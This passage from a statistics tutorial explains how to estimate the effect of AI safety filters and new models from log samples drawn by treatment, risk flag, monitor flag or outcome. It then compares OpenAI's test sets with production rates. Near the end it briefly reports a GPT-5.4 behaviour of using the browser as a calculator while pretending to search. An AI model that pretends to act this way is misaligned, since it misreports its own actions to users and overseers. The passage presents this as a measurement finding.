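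Calipers on the log odds avoid this problem if their width is a fixed number. But analysts often set the width as a fraction of the standard deviation of the log odds, and that standard deviation depends on the mix of conversations. In the invented service, it is 1.17 in the traffic and 1.47 in the sample.

### A doubly robust estimate for the treated

Odds weighting relies on the propensity model being right. The alternative is to model the outcome, using similar untreated conversations to predict each treated conversation's harm rate without the filter. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) combines the two. If either model is correct, the AIPW estimate is consistent, meaning it converges on the true effect as the sample grows. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

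Harada and Taguri (2025), in *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling*, set out a general estimator for effects that average over conversations according to some function of the propensity score. When that function is the propensity score itself, the effect is the ATT, and the terms involving a model of the treated outcomes cancel. Let m₀(x) be the predicted harm rate of an untreated conversation with covariates x, and n₁ the number of treated conversations in the sample. The estimator becomes

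ATT = (1 / n₁) × [ Σ over treated (Y − m₀(X)) − Σ over untreated odds(X) × (Y − m₀(X)) ]

The sum over the treated conversations compares what happened with what the outcome model predicts would have happened without the filter. The sum over the untreated conversations, which are weighted by odds to resemble the treated ones, measures the model's error where the outcome without the filter is known. Subtracting the second sum from the first corrects the prediction for that error.

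Here too, the sample odds are enough. An analyst who insisted on correcting for the sampling would multiply each treated term by p/q, and each untreated term by (1 − p)/(1 − q) and the true odds. By Heckman and Todd's relation,

[(1 − p) / (1 − q)] × true odds = (p / q) × sample odds

so p/q multiplies every term and cancels when she divides by the weighted number of treated conversations. For low-risk conversations in the example, 1.92 × 0.0101 and 0.08 × 0.2424 both equal 0.0194. Since n₁ is just q times the sample size, the estimator needs the sample propensities and the sample share and nothing from outside. The outcome model needs no correction either, because the analyst fits it to untreated conversations only, and they all have the same design weight. Kennedy and colleagues prove the general point for studies that sample by exposure, with or without matching. Efficient, doubly robust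 estimators of the ATT are computationally equivalent to the standard ones that ignore the sampling. They add that the same is not true of average effects in general.

Replacing each model in turn with a deliberately crude one demonstrates the double robustness. The crude outcome model predicts 2.575% harm for every conversation, and the crude propensity model gives every conversation odds of 1.

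| Illustration: models used | Treated term | Untreated term | Estimated ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by risk level | −6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Crude outcome, odds by risk level | −0.875 | 5.625 | −6.5 |
| Outcome by risk level, crude odds | −6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Both crude | −0.875 | 0 | −0.875 |

When both models omit risk, the estimate returns to the raw gap. Double robustness gives the analyst two chances to model the observed covariates correctly, but it does not remove bias from a confounder that neither model includes.

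### Design weights and the average effect

The ATE requires p. The design weight of a conversation is its group's share of the traffic divided by its group's share of the sample:

- treated: p / q = 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08
- untreated: (1 − p) / (1 − q) = 0.96 / 0.5 = 1.92

These weights average 1 over the sample. The traffic contains 125 conversations for each one in the sample, and multiplying the weights by 125 gives 10 and 240, the inverses of the sampling rates. Each treated conversation in the sample stands for 10 treated conversations in the traffic, and each untreated one stands for 240 untreated ones. Survey statisticians call weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection Horvitz–Thompson weighting.

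Harada and Taguri treat such designs as two-phase sampling, in which researchers record information that is easy to collect on everyone and information that is harder to collect on a subsample. One of their examples is a European cohort of more than 500,000 people who all answered questionnaires and gave biological samples. Researchers run the expensive laboratory tests only on people who develop a disease and on a random subcohort. A safety log has the same structure if the system records the filter's action for every conversation and reviewers grade only a few thousand replies.

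There are three ways to get from design weights to the ATE. Zhang, Hu and Liu (2019) study all three in *Estimating the Population Average Treatment Effect in Observational Studies with Choice-Based Sampling*, for the case where the population share is known. They had medical research in mind, where this sampling design is useful if one of the treatments being compared is uncommon.

**Averaging the group effects.** The analyst estimates the effect at each covariate value, then averages these effects over the sample using the design weights. In the example, the weights turn the 4,100 low-risk conversations into 6,400 (800 × 0.08 + 3,300 × 1.92) and the 3,900 high-risk ones into 1,600. This restores the traffic's 80:20 mix, so the weighted average recovers the true ATE of −2.0. If the log records the risk level of every conversation, she can take the mix from the log and use the sample only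 for the harm rates.

Dividing the sample odds by 24 gives corrected odds of 0.0101 and 0.1905, or propensities of 1% and 16%. The analyst then weights each treated conversation by its design weight divided by its corrected propensity, e(x), and each untreated one by its design weight divided by 1 − e(x).

| Illustration: sampled conversations | Number | Combined weight | Weighted number | Weighted harmful replies |
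|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, low-risk | 800 | 0.08 / 0.01 = 8 | 6,400 | 32 |
| Treated, high-risk | 3,200 | 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5 | 1,600 | 32 |
| Untreated, low-risk | 3,300 | 1.92 / 0.99 = 1.94 | 6,400 | 64 |
| Untreated, high-risk | 700 | 1.92 / 0.84 = 2.29 | 1,600 | 160 |

After reweighting, each arm represents all the traffic. The harm rate is 64 in 8,000 (0.8%) with the filter and 224 in 8,000 (2.8%) without it, a difference of −2.0 percentage points.

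Manski and Lerman's method supplies the corrected propensities by another path. They fitted the choice model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and weighted each person's contribution to undo the sampling. Akashi and Horie write out the version for a treatment with two values:

maximise Σ [ (p / q) × D × log e(X) + ((1 − p) / (1 − q)) × (1 − D) × log(1 − e(X)) ]

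With two risk levels, the solution is the weighted treated share at each level, which is 64 of 6,400 (1%) at one and 256 of 1,600 (16%) at the other. Weighted fitting works for probits and other models as well as logits, so it is the safer default for a parametric model other than a logit. For a correctly specified logit, it converges to the same answer as fitting without weights and then shifting the intercept. If the logit is only an approximation, the two methods can give different answers, because the weighted fit is the best approximation over the traffic, while the unweighted fit is the best one over the sample.

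**Weighted AIPW.** The doubly robust version starts from predictions for every conversation, both with the filter, m₁(x), and without it, m₀(x), and adds corrections from the observed outcomes:

ATE = (1 / n) × Σ w × [ m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − D) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X)) ]

Here n is the sample size, w is the design weight and e(x) is the corrected propensity. If the outcome models are right, the predictions alone give −2.0 percentage points and the corrections average zero. If the models instead crudely predict 1.7% for every treated conversation and 2.575% for every untreated one, the predictions alone give −0.875 points. The treated correction is then 0.8 − 1.7 = −0.9 and the untreated correction is 2.8 − 2.575 = 0.225, so the estimate is still −0.875 − 0.9 − 0.225 = −2.0 points.

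The three methods agree here because the example has only two covariate cells and the analyst models both exactly. With many covariates, their estimates will differ. Averaging the group effects requires a correct outcome model, inverse weighting requires a correct propensity model, and AIPW requires only one of the two to be correct. Zhang and colleagues show that when an analyst estimates both models by machine learning, the product of the models' errors bounds the remaining error in AIPW, so two fairly good models can yield a very good estimate. Weighted AIPW is therefore the best choice for most logs, although it still requires the correct p.

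### Correcting the weights but not the propensities

An analyst can apply design weights and still get the wrong answer if she fits the propensity model to the sample without them. The mistake is easy to miss because she then multiplies the inverse propensity weights from that model by the design weights, which seems to correct for the sampling.

Her treated weights are 0.08 / 0.195 = 0.41 at low risk and 0.08 / 0.821 = 0.0975 at high risk. When she normalises, she divides the weighted harm in the treated arm by the sum of these weights. The 0.08 is a factor in both, so it cancels, as does the 1.92 in the untreated arm. She is left with inverse weighting by the sample propensities, as if she had used no design weights, and this reproduces the sample's mix of 51.25% low-risk and 48.75% high-risk conversations. The harm rates are 1.23% with the filter and 5.39% without it, so the estimated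 effect is −4.16 points.

Because of the same cancellation, a normalised estimator with corrected propensities gives −2.0 even if the analyst forgets to multiply by the design weights. The correction must therefore be made in the propensities. Harada and Taguri weight both the propensity model and the comparison of outcomes by the inverse sampling probabilities for this reason.

Without normalising, either shortcut gives an estimate that is far off. Using design weights with uncorrected propensities gives −10.2 points. Using corrected propensities without design weights gives +8.5 points, which would mean the filter caused harm. A reader would at least have reason to doubt these estimates, whereas −4.16 looks plausible.

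Summing the combined weights in each arm before normalising reveals the mistake. Each sum should be roughly the sample size, 8,000, but uncorrected propensities give 640 for the treated arm and 15,360 for the untreated arm.

### Regression without an interaction

Many analysts would instead run a linear regression of harm on treatment and risk level and take the coefficient on treatment as the effect. This assumes that the filter has the same effect at both risk levels. Its effects are actually −0.5 and −8 points, so the coefficient is a weighted average of the two. Least squares weights each risk level by its number of conversations times the variance of treatment there, which is the treated share multiplied by the untreated share. A risk level therefore gets more weight per conversation the closer its treatment is to an even split.

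| Illustration: weight given to each risk level | Low-risk | High-risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 80% | 20% | −2.00 |
| Regression without design weights | 52.9% | 47.1% | −4.04 |
| Regression with design weights | 22.8% | 77.2% | −6.29 |
| ATT | 20% | 80% | −6.50 |

Design weights make the regression a worse estimate of the ATE. They restore the true propensities of 1% and 16%, which makes the variance of treatment 0.0099 at low risk and 0.1344 at high risk. High-risk conversations therefore dominate the estimate, even though they make up only a fifth of the traffic. When a treatment is rare at every covariate value, its variance is almost equal to the propensity score, and weighting by the propensity score gives the ATT. The weighted regression therefore gives an estimate near −6.5 for any rarely used filter of this kind.

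Harada and Taguri include this average among the effects they study, as the effect for the overlap population, meaning conversations that could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. It is a legitimate quantity, but few people asking about a filter want to know it. *Causal Inference With Survey Data* describes a wider family of effects, which also includes averages over a chosen part of the covariate range, such as high-risk traffic.

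Adding an interaction between treatment and risk level fixes the regression by letting the effect differ by risk level. The analyst should first centre the risk variable by subtracting the high-risk share of the population of interest. If risk is 1 for high and 0 for low, and she subtracts the share in the traffic, 0.2, the coefficient on treatment is −0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −2.0. Subtracting the share in the treated group, 0.8, gives the ATT of −6.5. Subtracting the unweighted sample mean of 0.4875, which much software would use by default, gives −4.16 again.

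The problem does not arise in a uniformly randomised rollout, because the regression then weights each covariate value by its share of the traffic, apart from chance variation.

### The procedure

The steps below assume that reviewers sampled by treatment status alone and that the covariates account for the confounding.

1. Decide which effect answers the question, and list the covariates that the system recorded before the intervention acted.
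2. Count treated conversations and all conversations in the full log, over the same period and the same part of the service from which the reviewers drew. If nobody can provide the full counts, p becomes a further source of uncertainty in the ATE.
3. Calculate q from the conversations that the reviewers actually graded, even if the plan called for a slightly different share. Zhang and colleagues show that, when averaging group effects, using the actual share costs no precision in large samples.
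4. Fit the propensity model to the sample without weights and convert its predictions to odds. Weight the untreated conversations by these odds and check that their covariates now match those of the treated ones.
5. Estimate the ATT with the AIPW formula for the treated, using the sample odds as they are. Reverse the roles of the two groups for the ATU.
6. For the ATE, compute the design weights p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q). Divide the sample odds by [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − p)/p] and convert them back to propensities, or refit the model with design weights. The weighted mean of the corrected propensities should equal p: here, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%.
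7. Estimate the ATE by weighted AIPW with the corrected propensities, and check that the combined weights in each arm add up to about the sample size.
8. Compare the result with p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU. If the two differ by more than the imprecision of the models can explain, look first for an uncorrected propensity.

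## Logs sampled by a risk flag or by the outcome

Reviewers often ask for "flagged" conversations, which can mean those on which the filter acted, those that looked risky before the model replied, or those that a monitor or a user judged harmful afterwards. Each kind of sample distorts different quantities. The weights in the last section correct only for sampling by treatment status, so they work only for the first kind of sample.

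### What the flag records

The name of a field in the log is a poor guide to its meaning, so the analyst needs the rule by which the system wrote it. A useful test is whether the flag could have come out differently if the intervention had been switched off. If it could not, she can treat the flag as a covariate. If it could, the flag is partly a result of the intervention. The answer depends on the intervention as well as on the flag:

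| What set the flag | If the intervention is an output filter | If the intervention is a new model |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that read the user's first message | Before the treatment | Before the treatment |
| A classifier that read the model's draft | Before the treatment | After the treatment |
| The filter, when it blocked or rewrote the draft | The treatment itself | After the treatment |
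| A monitor or a user, on seeing the delivered reply | After the treatment | After the treatment |

A new model can change the score of any user message after the first, because the user is reacting to the model's earlier replies. Either intervention can change the overall score of a finished conversation, because that score covers the replies too.

If the same classifier triggers the filter every time it flags a conversation, its flag records treatment status. In a shadow deployment, no flagged conversation is treated, so the flag records only risk.

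### A flag set before the reply

Suppose the flag W in the invented service is the risk level itself, and reviewers read 4,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk conversations, chosen without regard to the filter. The draw is random within each risk level, so the harm rates within each level match those in the traffic, and the effects of −0.5 and −8 points are unchanged. The propensity scores of 1% and 16% are also unchanged and need no correction.

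Sampling by risk biases the unweighted ATT and ATE. The sample contains 40 treated low-risk conversations and 640 treated high-risk ones, so 94% of the treated group is high-risk instead of 80%. The unweighted ATT is therefore −7.56 points instead of −6.5. The unweighted ATE counts the two risk levels equally and comes to −4.25 points instead of −2.0. Sampling by treatment did not bias the ATT because it preserved the treated group's mix of risk levels, which sampling by risk changes.

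This design also yields only 680 treated conversations, about 13 of them with a harmful reply. Reviewers who want more may set a quota of, say, 2,000 conversations for each of the four combinations of treatment and risk. The treated and untreated groups are then each half low-risk and half high-risk, and the ATT and the ATE both come out at −4.25 points.

Weights based on p and q can't correct this. Half of the sample is treated, as in the earlier design, so the weights are again 0.08 for treated cases and 1.92 for untreated ones. They shrink the treated group relative to the untreated one, but half of each group is still high-risk, so both estimates stay at −4.25. Dividing the sample odds of treatment by 24 also fails, because no single factor corrects the odds at both risk levels. The sample odds are now 1 to 1 at each level, which is 99 times the true odds at low risk and 5.25 times the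 true odds at high risk.

The analyst needs the number of conversations in each cell of the full log:

| Illustration: cell | In traffic | In sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, low-risk | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Treated, high-risk | 32,000 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Untreated, low-risk | 792,000 | 2,000 | 396 |
| Untreated, high-risk | 168,000 | 2,000 | 84 |

With these weights, the treated group is again 80% high-risk, which gives an ATT of −6.5 points. The whole weighted sample is 20% high-risk, which gives an ATE of −2.0 points. The ATT depends only on the ratio of the first two counts.

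Song and Yu call the four shares of the traffic the population share vector. A company can count the four cells in its log if the log records the flag for every conversation, but not if the company computes the flag only for conversations that reviewers open.

### Which group may be drawn by risk

Reviewers who only want the ATT can still use risk quotas to sample untreated conversations. These conversations enter the ATT formula only through their harm rate at each covariate value, so their mix of covariate values doesn't matter.

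For example, reviewers could draw 4,000 treated conversations at random, which gives the usual 800 low-risk and 3,200 high-risk ones, and then draw 2,000 untreated conversations from each risk level. About 20 of the low-risk untreated conversations and 200 of the high-risk ones end in harm. These rates are still 1% and 10%, so the treated group would have had a harm rate of 8.2% without the filter, and the ATT is −6.5 points. Odds weighting accounts for this sampling automatically. The sample odds of treatment are 800 to 2,000 at low risk and 3,200 to 2,000 at high risk, so multiplying each set of 2,000 untreated conversations by its odds gives 800 and 3,200, the same counts as in the treated group.

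The quota also directs more of the reading to high-risk comparison conversations, which matters because four-fifths of the treated conversations must be compared with high-risk ones. The sample now has 2,000 of these comparison conversations instead of 700.

Applying the same quota to the treated group would change the mix of conversations that the ATT averages over. For the ATU, the treated conversations can be sampled by risk, but the untreated ones can't. The ATE depends on the mix in both groups.

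| Illustration: how reviewers draw 8,000 conversations | ATT without weights | ATE without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 treated and 4,000 untreated, each at random | −6.50 | −4.16 |
| 4,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk | −7.56 | −4.25 |
| 2,000 from each cell | −4.25 | −4.25 |
| Treated at random, untreated half low-risk and half high-risk | −6.50 | −5.38 |
| Treated half low-risk and half high-risk, untreated at random | −4.25 | −3.03 |
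| True effect | −6.50 | −2.00 |

The fourth design works only if the analyst adjusts for whatever the reviewers used to draw the untreated conversations. Suppose they used a classifier that flags a quarter of the untreated high-risk conversations. Of the flagged conversations, 25% end in harm, compared with 5% of the rest, so the overall rate is still 10%. If reviewers take half of their untreated high-risk sample from the flagged quarter, the rate in that sample is 15%. An analyst who adjusts only for the two risk levels would then estimate the filter's effect on high-risk conversations as −13 percentage points instead of −8. She can correct this by adding the classifier's flag to the covariates, if the log also records it for the treated conversations, or by weighting the untreated conversations by the inverse of their sampling rates.

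### Sampling by outcome

Harmful replies are rare, so reviewers may want to collect them directly and compare them with harmless ones. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design, with harmful replies as the cases and harmless ones as the controls.

The invented service produced 25,400 harmful replies and 974,600 harmless ones. If reviewers draw 4,000 of each, a harmful reply has a 15.7% chance of entering the sample and a harmless one has a 0.41% chance. The high-risk part of the sample then looks like this:

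| Illustration: high-risk conversations | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the sample | 101 | 2,646 |
| Harmless, in the sample | 129 | 621 |
| Harm rate in the sample | 43.9% | 81.0% |
| Harm rate in traffic | 2% | 10% |

The difference in the sample is about −37 points, but the true effect is −8. Adjusting for risk doesn't help, because these conversations all have the same risk level. Sampling by treatment or risk doesn't change the harm rate within a cell, but sampling by outcome changes it directly.

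The odds ratio, which is the odds of harm with the filter divided by the odds without it, is the same in the sample as in the traffic. It is (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90), or 0.184, in the traffic and (101 / 129) / (2,646 / 621), or 0.184, in the sample. Oversampling harmful replies multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the two sampling rates, about 38.4, in both the treated and untreated groups, so the factor cancels in the odds ratio. The algebra is the same as for the odds relation for treatment, with the outcome in place of the treatment.

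A logistic regression of harm on treatment and covariates therefore gives the right coefficients in a case-control sample, except for the intercept, which rises by ln 38.4, or about 3.65. This result is usually credited to Prentice and Pyke (1979), which *Estimation Based on Case-Control Designs with Known Prevalence Probability* (van der Laan, 2008) lists among the key works on the subject. The regression needs an interaction between treatment and risk here because the odds ratio for treatment is 0.184 at high risk and 0.497 at low risk.

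Under unconfoundedness, the odds ratio at a given covariate value also has a causal meaning. It equals the odds of harm if everyone at that value were treated, divided by the odds if no one were. Jun and Lee (2020), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, credit this result to Holland and Rubin (1988).

Few decisions depend on an odds ratio, though. A manager wants to know how many harmful replies the filter prevents, and an odds ratio of 0.184 could mean that it cuts the rate of harmful replies from 10% to 2% or from 70% to 30%.

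### Restoring the risk difference

To estimate the effect in percentage points, the analyst needs the harm rate in the traffic. Van der Laan weights each case by that rate and each control by one minus that rate, divided by the number of controls per case. The harm rate here is 2.54%, and there is one control per case, so the weights are 0.0254 and 0.9746. Among treated high-risk conversations, the 101 harmful replies have a total weight of 2.56 and the 129 harmless ones have a total weight of 125.4, which gives a harm rate of 2%. The same calculation recovers the untreated rate of 10%.

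The weights also restore the makeup of the rest of the traffic. The weighted sample is 4% treated and 20% high-risk, so the analyst can estimate any of the three averages with the methods for a random sample. Van der Laan proves that a doubly robust estimator remains doubly robust after this weighting, and that an efficient one remains efficient. He also advises an analyst who doesn't know the rate to report results for a range of plausible values.

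Jun and Lee work out how much that range matters. If the analyst knows only an upper limit for the harm rate, the risk ratio, meaning the harm rate with the filter divided by the rate without it, lies between the odds ratio and the value implied by the limit. They derive bounds for the difference in harm rates too. For high-risk conversations in the invented service, their approach gives:

| Illustration: what is known of the harm rate in traffic | Risk ratio | Effect in points |
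|---|---|---|
| It is 2.54% | 0.20 | −8.0 |
| It is at most 5% | 0.184 to 0.216 | −14.4 to 0 |
| Nothing | 0.184 to 1 | −40 to 0 |

A rough upper limit on the share of harmful replies is nearly enough to estimate the risk ratio, but it barely helps with the risk difference. An auditor who has a case-control sample and is told that fewer than 5% of replies are harmful could report that the filter removes about four-fifths of the harm at high risk. She couldn't tell whether it prevents 14 harmful replies in every hundred at that risk level or almost none.

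Epidemiologists often skip the bounds and treat the odds ratio as the risk ratio because the disease is rare. Jun and Lee warn that rarity alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. In their example, 1% of the population are cases, and 70% of cases were treated, against 10% of controls. The odds ratio is 21 and the risk ratio about 19.7. Their further claim that a treatment with no effect could show an odds ratio of about 2.4 here can't be right, since both ratios equal 1 when there is no effect. The error in the invented service is also modest, 0.184 against 0.20, and it comes from the high-risk group, where harm without the filter is not rare.

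They also derive bounds that replace unconfoundedness with two other assumptions. The first is reasonable for a filter, since it requires only that the filter never turn a harmless reply into a harmful one. The second would require the conversations the filter selects to be at least as safe as those it leaves alone. This suits their applications, such as private schooling and entry to a selective university in Pakistan, because the people who choose the treatment tend to have better prospects anyway. A safety filter selects riskier conversations, so the bounds for an unknown harm rate under unconfoundedness suit it better.

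### Comparing harmful replies with all traffic

Researchers can avoid the rare-outcome approximation by comparing the cases with a random sample of the whole population, without finding out who in that sample is a case. Jun and Lee call this case-population sampling. One of their examples combines a survey of drug-trafficking gangs in Rio de Janeiro with the Brazilian census. Under unconfoundedness, the odds of treatment among the cases divided by the odds of treatment in the population sample are exactly the risk ratio at each covariate value.

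A chat service's log can serve as the census if it records the filter's action and the risk level of every conversation. Among the sampled high-risk replies that were harmful, 101 were treated and 2,646 were not, so the odds of treatment are 0.038. Among all high-risk conversations, the odds are 32,000 to 168,000, or 0.19. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the true risk ratio, 0.20, without reviewers grading any harmless replies. Estimating the effect in percentage points still requires the harm rate.

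A randomised rollout makes this simpler because the company sets the odds of treatment. If a new and an old model each serve half of the traffic, and a random sample of harmful replies contains 1,000 from the new model and 3,000 from the old, the new model's harm rate is a third of the old one's. *Estimation Based on Case-Control Designs with Known Incidence Probability* (van der Laan, 2008), the technical report behind his article, shows that case-control studies within randomised trials allow such estimates without the outcome rate, but that knowing the rate makes them significantly more precise.

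All of this assumes that someone can draw harmful replies at random. Epidemiologists can get a list of cases from hospitals and disease registers, but a chat service has no list of harmful replies until reviewers grade its traffic. Before then, the harmful replies it knows about are usually those that a monitor or its users happened to catch.

### A flag set after the reply

Suppose a monitor checks every delivered reply in the invented service. It flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones, whether or not the filter acted. Reviewers grade only the flagged conversations, and they grade them correctly.

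| Illustration: high-risk conversations | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Served | 168,000 | 32,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 15,120 | 576 |
| Harmless and flagged | 1,512 | 314 |
| Harm rate among the flagged | 90.9% | 64.7% |
| Flagged harms per conversation served | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| True harm rate | 10% | 2% |

Among flagged conversations, the harm rate falls from 90.9% to 64.7%, a reduction of 29%, whereas the filter's true reduction is 80%. Most of the replies the filter repaired are missing because they no longer trigger the monitor's flag. The treated conversations that are still flagged are mostly the filter's failures, plus false alarms.

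The reviewers have measured the monitor's precision in each group, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision falls when harm becomes rarer, even if the monitor stays the same, because there are fewer harmful replies to catch and about as many harmless ones to flag by mistake. With a perfect monitor, every flagged reply would be harmful in both groups, so the filter would appear to do nothing even if it prevented much of the harm.

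A larger flagged sample has the same bias, and so does a finer adjustment for risk. One fix is to grade some unflagged conversations too and weight the flagged and unflagged results by their shares of the traffic. The monitor flags 2.78% of treated high-risk conversations. Of these, 64.7% are harmful, compared with 0.21% of the unflagged ones. The weighted harm rate is 1.8% + 0.2% = 2%. For the untreated group, the same calculation gives 9% + 1% = 10%, so the estimated effect is again −8 points. Estimating the unflagged rate takes many graded conversations, since 500 unflagged treated conversations would contain about one harmful reply.

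The easier repair is to change the denominator to the number of conversations served. If reviewers confirm each flagged harm, the rates are then 9.0% and 1.8%. This gives the correct reduction of 80%, but the difference is −7.2 points instead of −8 because the monitor misses a tenth of the harm in both groups. Counting flags without confirming them is less accurate because false alarms don't fall with the harm. Flags per conversation drop from 9.9% to 2.78%, a reduction of 72%.

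Both the simpler repair and the odds ratio depend on the monitor working equally well in the two groups. If it does, flagging is sampling by outcome, at 90% for harmful replies and 1% for harmless ones, and the odds ratio among flagged conversations is still 0.184. But if the filter removes blatant harm and leaves subtle harm, the monitor might catch only 60% of the harmful replies in the treated group. Confirmed harms would then fall from 9.0% to 1.2% of conversations served, and the filter would seem to remove 87% of the harm. A new model that writes in a different style could shift the monitor's error rates in either direction. Grading unflagged conversations in both groups avoids the assumption of equal accuracy and also tests it.

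### Conversations on which an earlier model failed

Developers often build a test set from conversations in which a deployed model misbehaved, then run its successor on them. This also samples by outcome, but the outcome is how the old model behaved.

Suppose the intervention in the invented example is a new model with the treated harm rates, and the old model has served all the traffic so far. The old model has produced 28,000 harmful replies, 20,000 of them to high-risk requests. The developer uses the conversations that led to those replies as a test set and has each model write a new reply to each one.

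| Illustration: what is compared | Old model | New model | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 2.8% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Test set, both models run afresh | 7.4% | 1.6% | 79% |
| Test set, with the old model's original replies | 100% | 1.6% | 98% |

The last row is wrong because the set contains only conversations on which the old model failed, and many of those failures were bad luck that a second attempt would not repeat. Running the old model again removes the effect of luck but doesn't restore the traffic's mix of requests, so the drop of 5.9 points is nearly three times the true drop.

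The example assumes that failures are random within each risk level. A real model will also fail on some requests every time. The test set then includes requests that expose the old model's weaknesses but omits those that expose only the new model's, because the old model handled them well. Reweighting can't fix this, because the omitted requests had no chance of entering the set.

### How OpenAI chose its production examples

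OpenAI has described several of its test sets in enough detail to match them to these designs. To test its o1 model in late 2024, it used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes the system card (the model's safety report), which says OpenAI took the 200 conversations in each content category with the highest moderation classifier score on the last user turn. This score is a risk flag set before the reply being tested. Two models that answer these conversations can be compared fairly at the top of the risk scale, but the result is not an average over WildChat, let alone over ChatGPT.

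Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead drew about 100,000 conversations at random from the same collection, WildChat. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and used the rates of bad behaviour in those replies to predict the rates in ChatGPT's own traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. For 95% of the predictions, the two rates were within about a factor of 11. The sample was still not a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic, since WildChat users volunteered their conversations two or three years earlier. The predictions were worst for behaviour tied to tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in WildChat.

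OpenAI introduced a test set named Production Benchmarks with the release of ChatGPT agent, before GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, it described the conversations in the set as "representative of production data". By December 2025, in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, it was describing them as "representative of challenging examples from production data". Only the earlier description suggests that the failure rate on the set estimates the failure rate in use.

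In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says that it built the evaluations around cases in which existing models fell short, and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. The two sets created for this update show by far the largest gains. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance. In the other eleven categories, the change ranged from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about 12. OpenAI reran the August model on the new sets, so it avoided the error in the last row of the table above. But building a set around older models' failures still favours the newer model. OpenAI had also trained the update for these two areas, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the gains came from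 the training and how much from the choice of cases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of before-and-after figures for the same update. In the table, the fall on the test sets is calculated from the published compliance scores.

| Fall in undesired replies | In production traffic | On the difficult test sets | In clinicians' ratings |
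|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The columns measure different things. In each area, the clinicians rated replies to between 507 and 677 challenging conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. The test-set results compare it with the August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI also uses as the baseline for the production figure on mental health.

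The production figures come closest to measuring the effect in actual use, but what they mean depends on how OpenAI found the conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten such messages. It therefore uses a detector, and accepts false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. At that prevalence, if a detector had the same error rates as the hypothetical monitor, 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

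False alarms don't necessarily distort the percentage reduction. If the detector uses only what users write, and the model handles the wrongly flagged conversations well both before and after the update, the false alarms lower both rates by the same proportion. If the detector also uses the model's replies, conversations are flagged after the treatment, and the reduction could be understated, as in the 29% example. OpenAI doesn't specify which text the detector uses.

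Besides updating the model, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It credits the self-harm figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model." Rerouting can change which conversations each model receives. The 65% is best read as the change in how ChatGPT as a whole handled the self-harm conversations that OpenAI detected, not as the effect of the new model alone. Calculating the number of bad replies averted would also require the rate before the update and the number of conversations.

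### Test scores beside production rates

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have since checked one of these test sets against real traffic. The set, called Challenging Prompts in OpenAI's system cards, consists of production prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. The paper compares the scores of successive GPT-5 models on these prompts with the rates of the same misbehaviour after release.

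| Change between models | Per 100,000 replies in production | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 to 17.8 | 15.9% to 2.1% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0% to 0% |

Failure rates on the prompts are far from those in production, as expected given the selection. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the hate prompts, about 400 times its rate in production. Changes on the prompts don't reliably match changes in production either. Hateful replies fell by roughly half in production while failures on the hate prompts fell by almost seven-eighths, and violent wrongdoing rose in one and fell in the other.

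A production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the set could not show a change. Even without those three, the prompts were right in seven of ten cases.

Williams and colleagues instead propose drawing a uniform sample of user turns from recent traffic, keeping each conversation up to the sampled turn, and having the unreleased model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction in 12 of the same 13 cases. When both models answer the same sampled turns, it also comes close to observing both potential outcomes, so confounding is no longer an issue. However, it covers only one reply and not how the user would have responded.

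Uniform sampling has limits too. The sample leaves out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic. The researchers sample turns rather than conversations, so long conversations count for more. The forecasts can also be badly wrong. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

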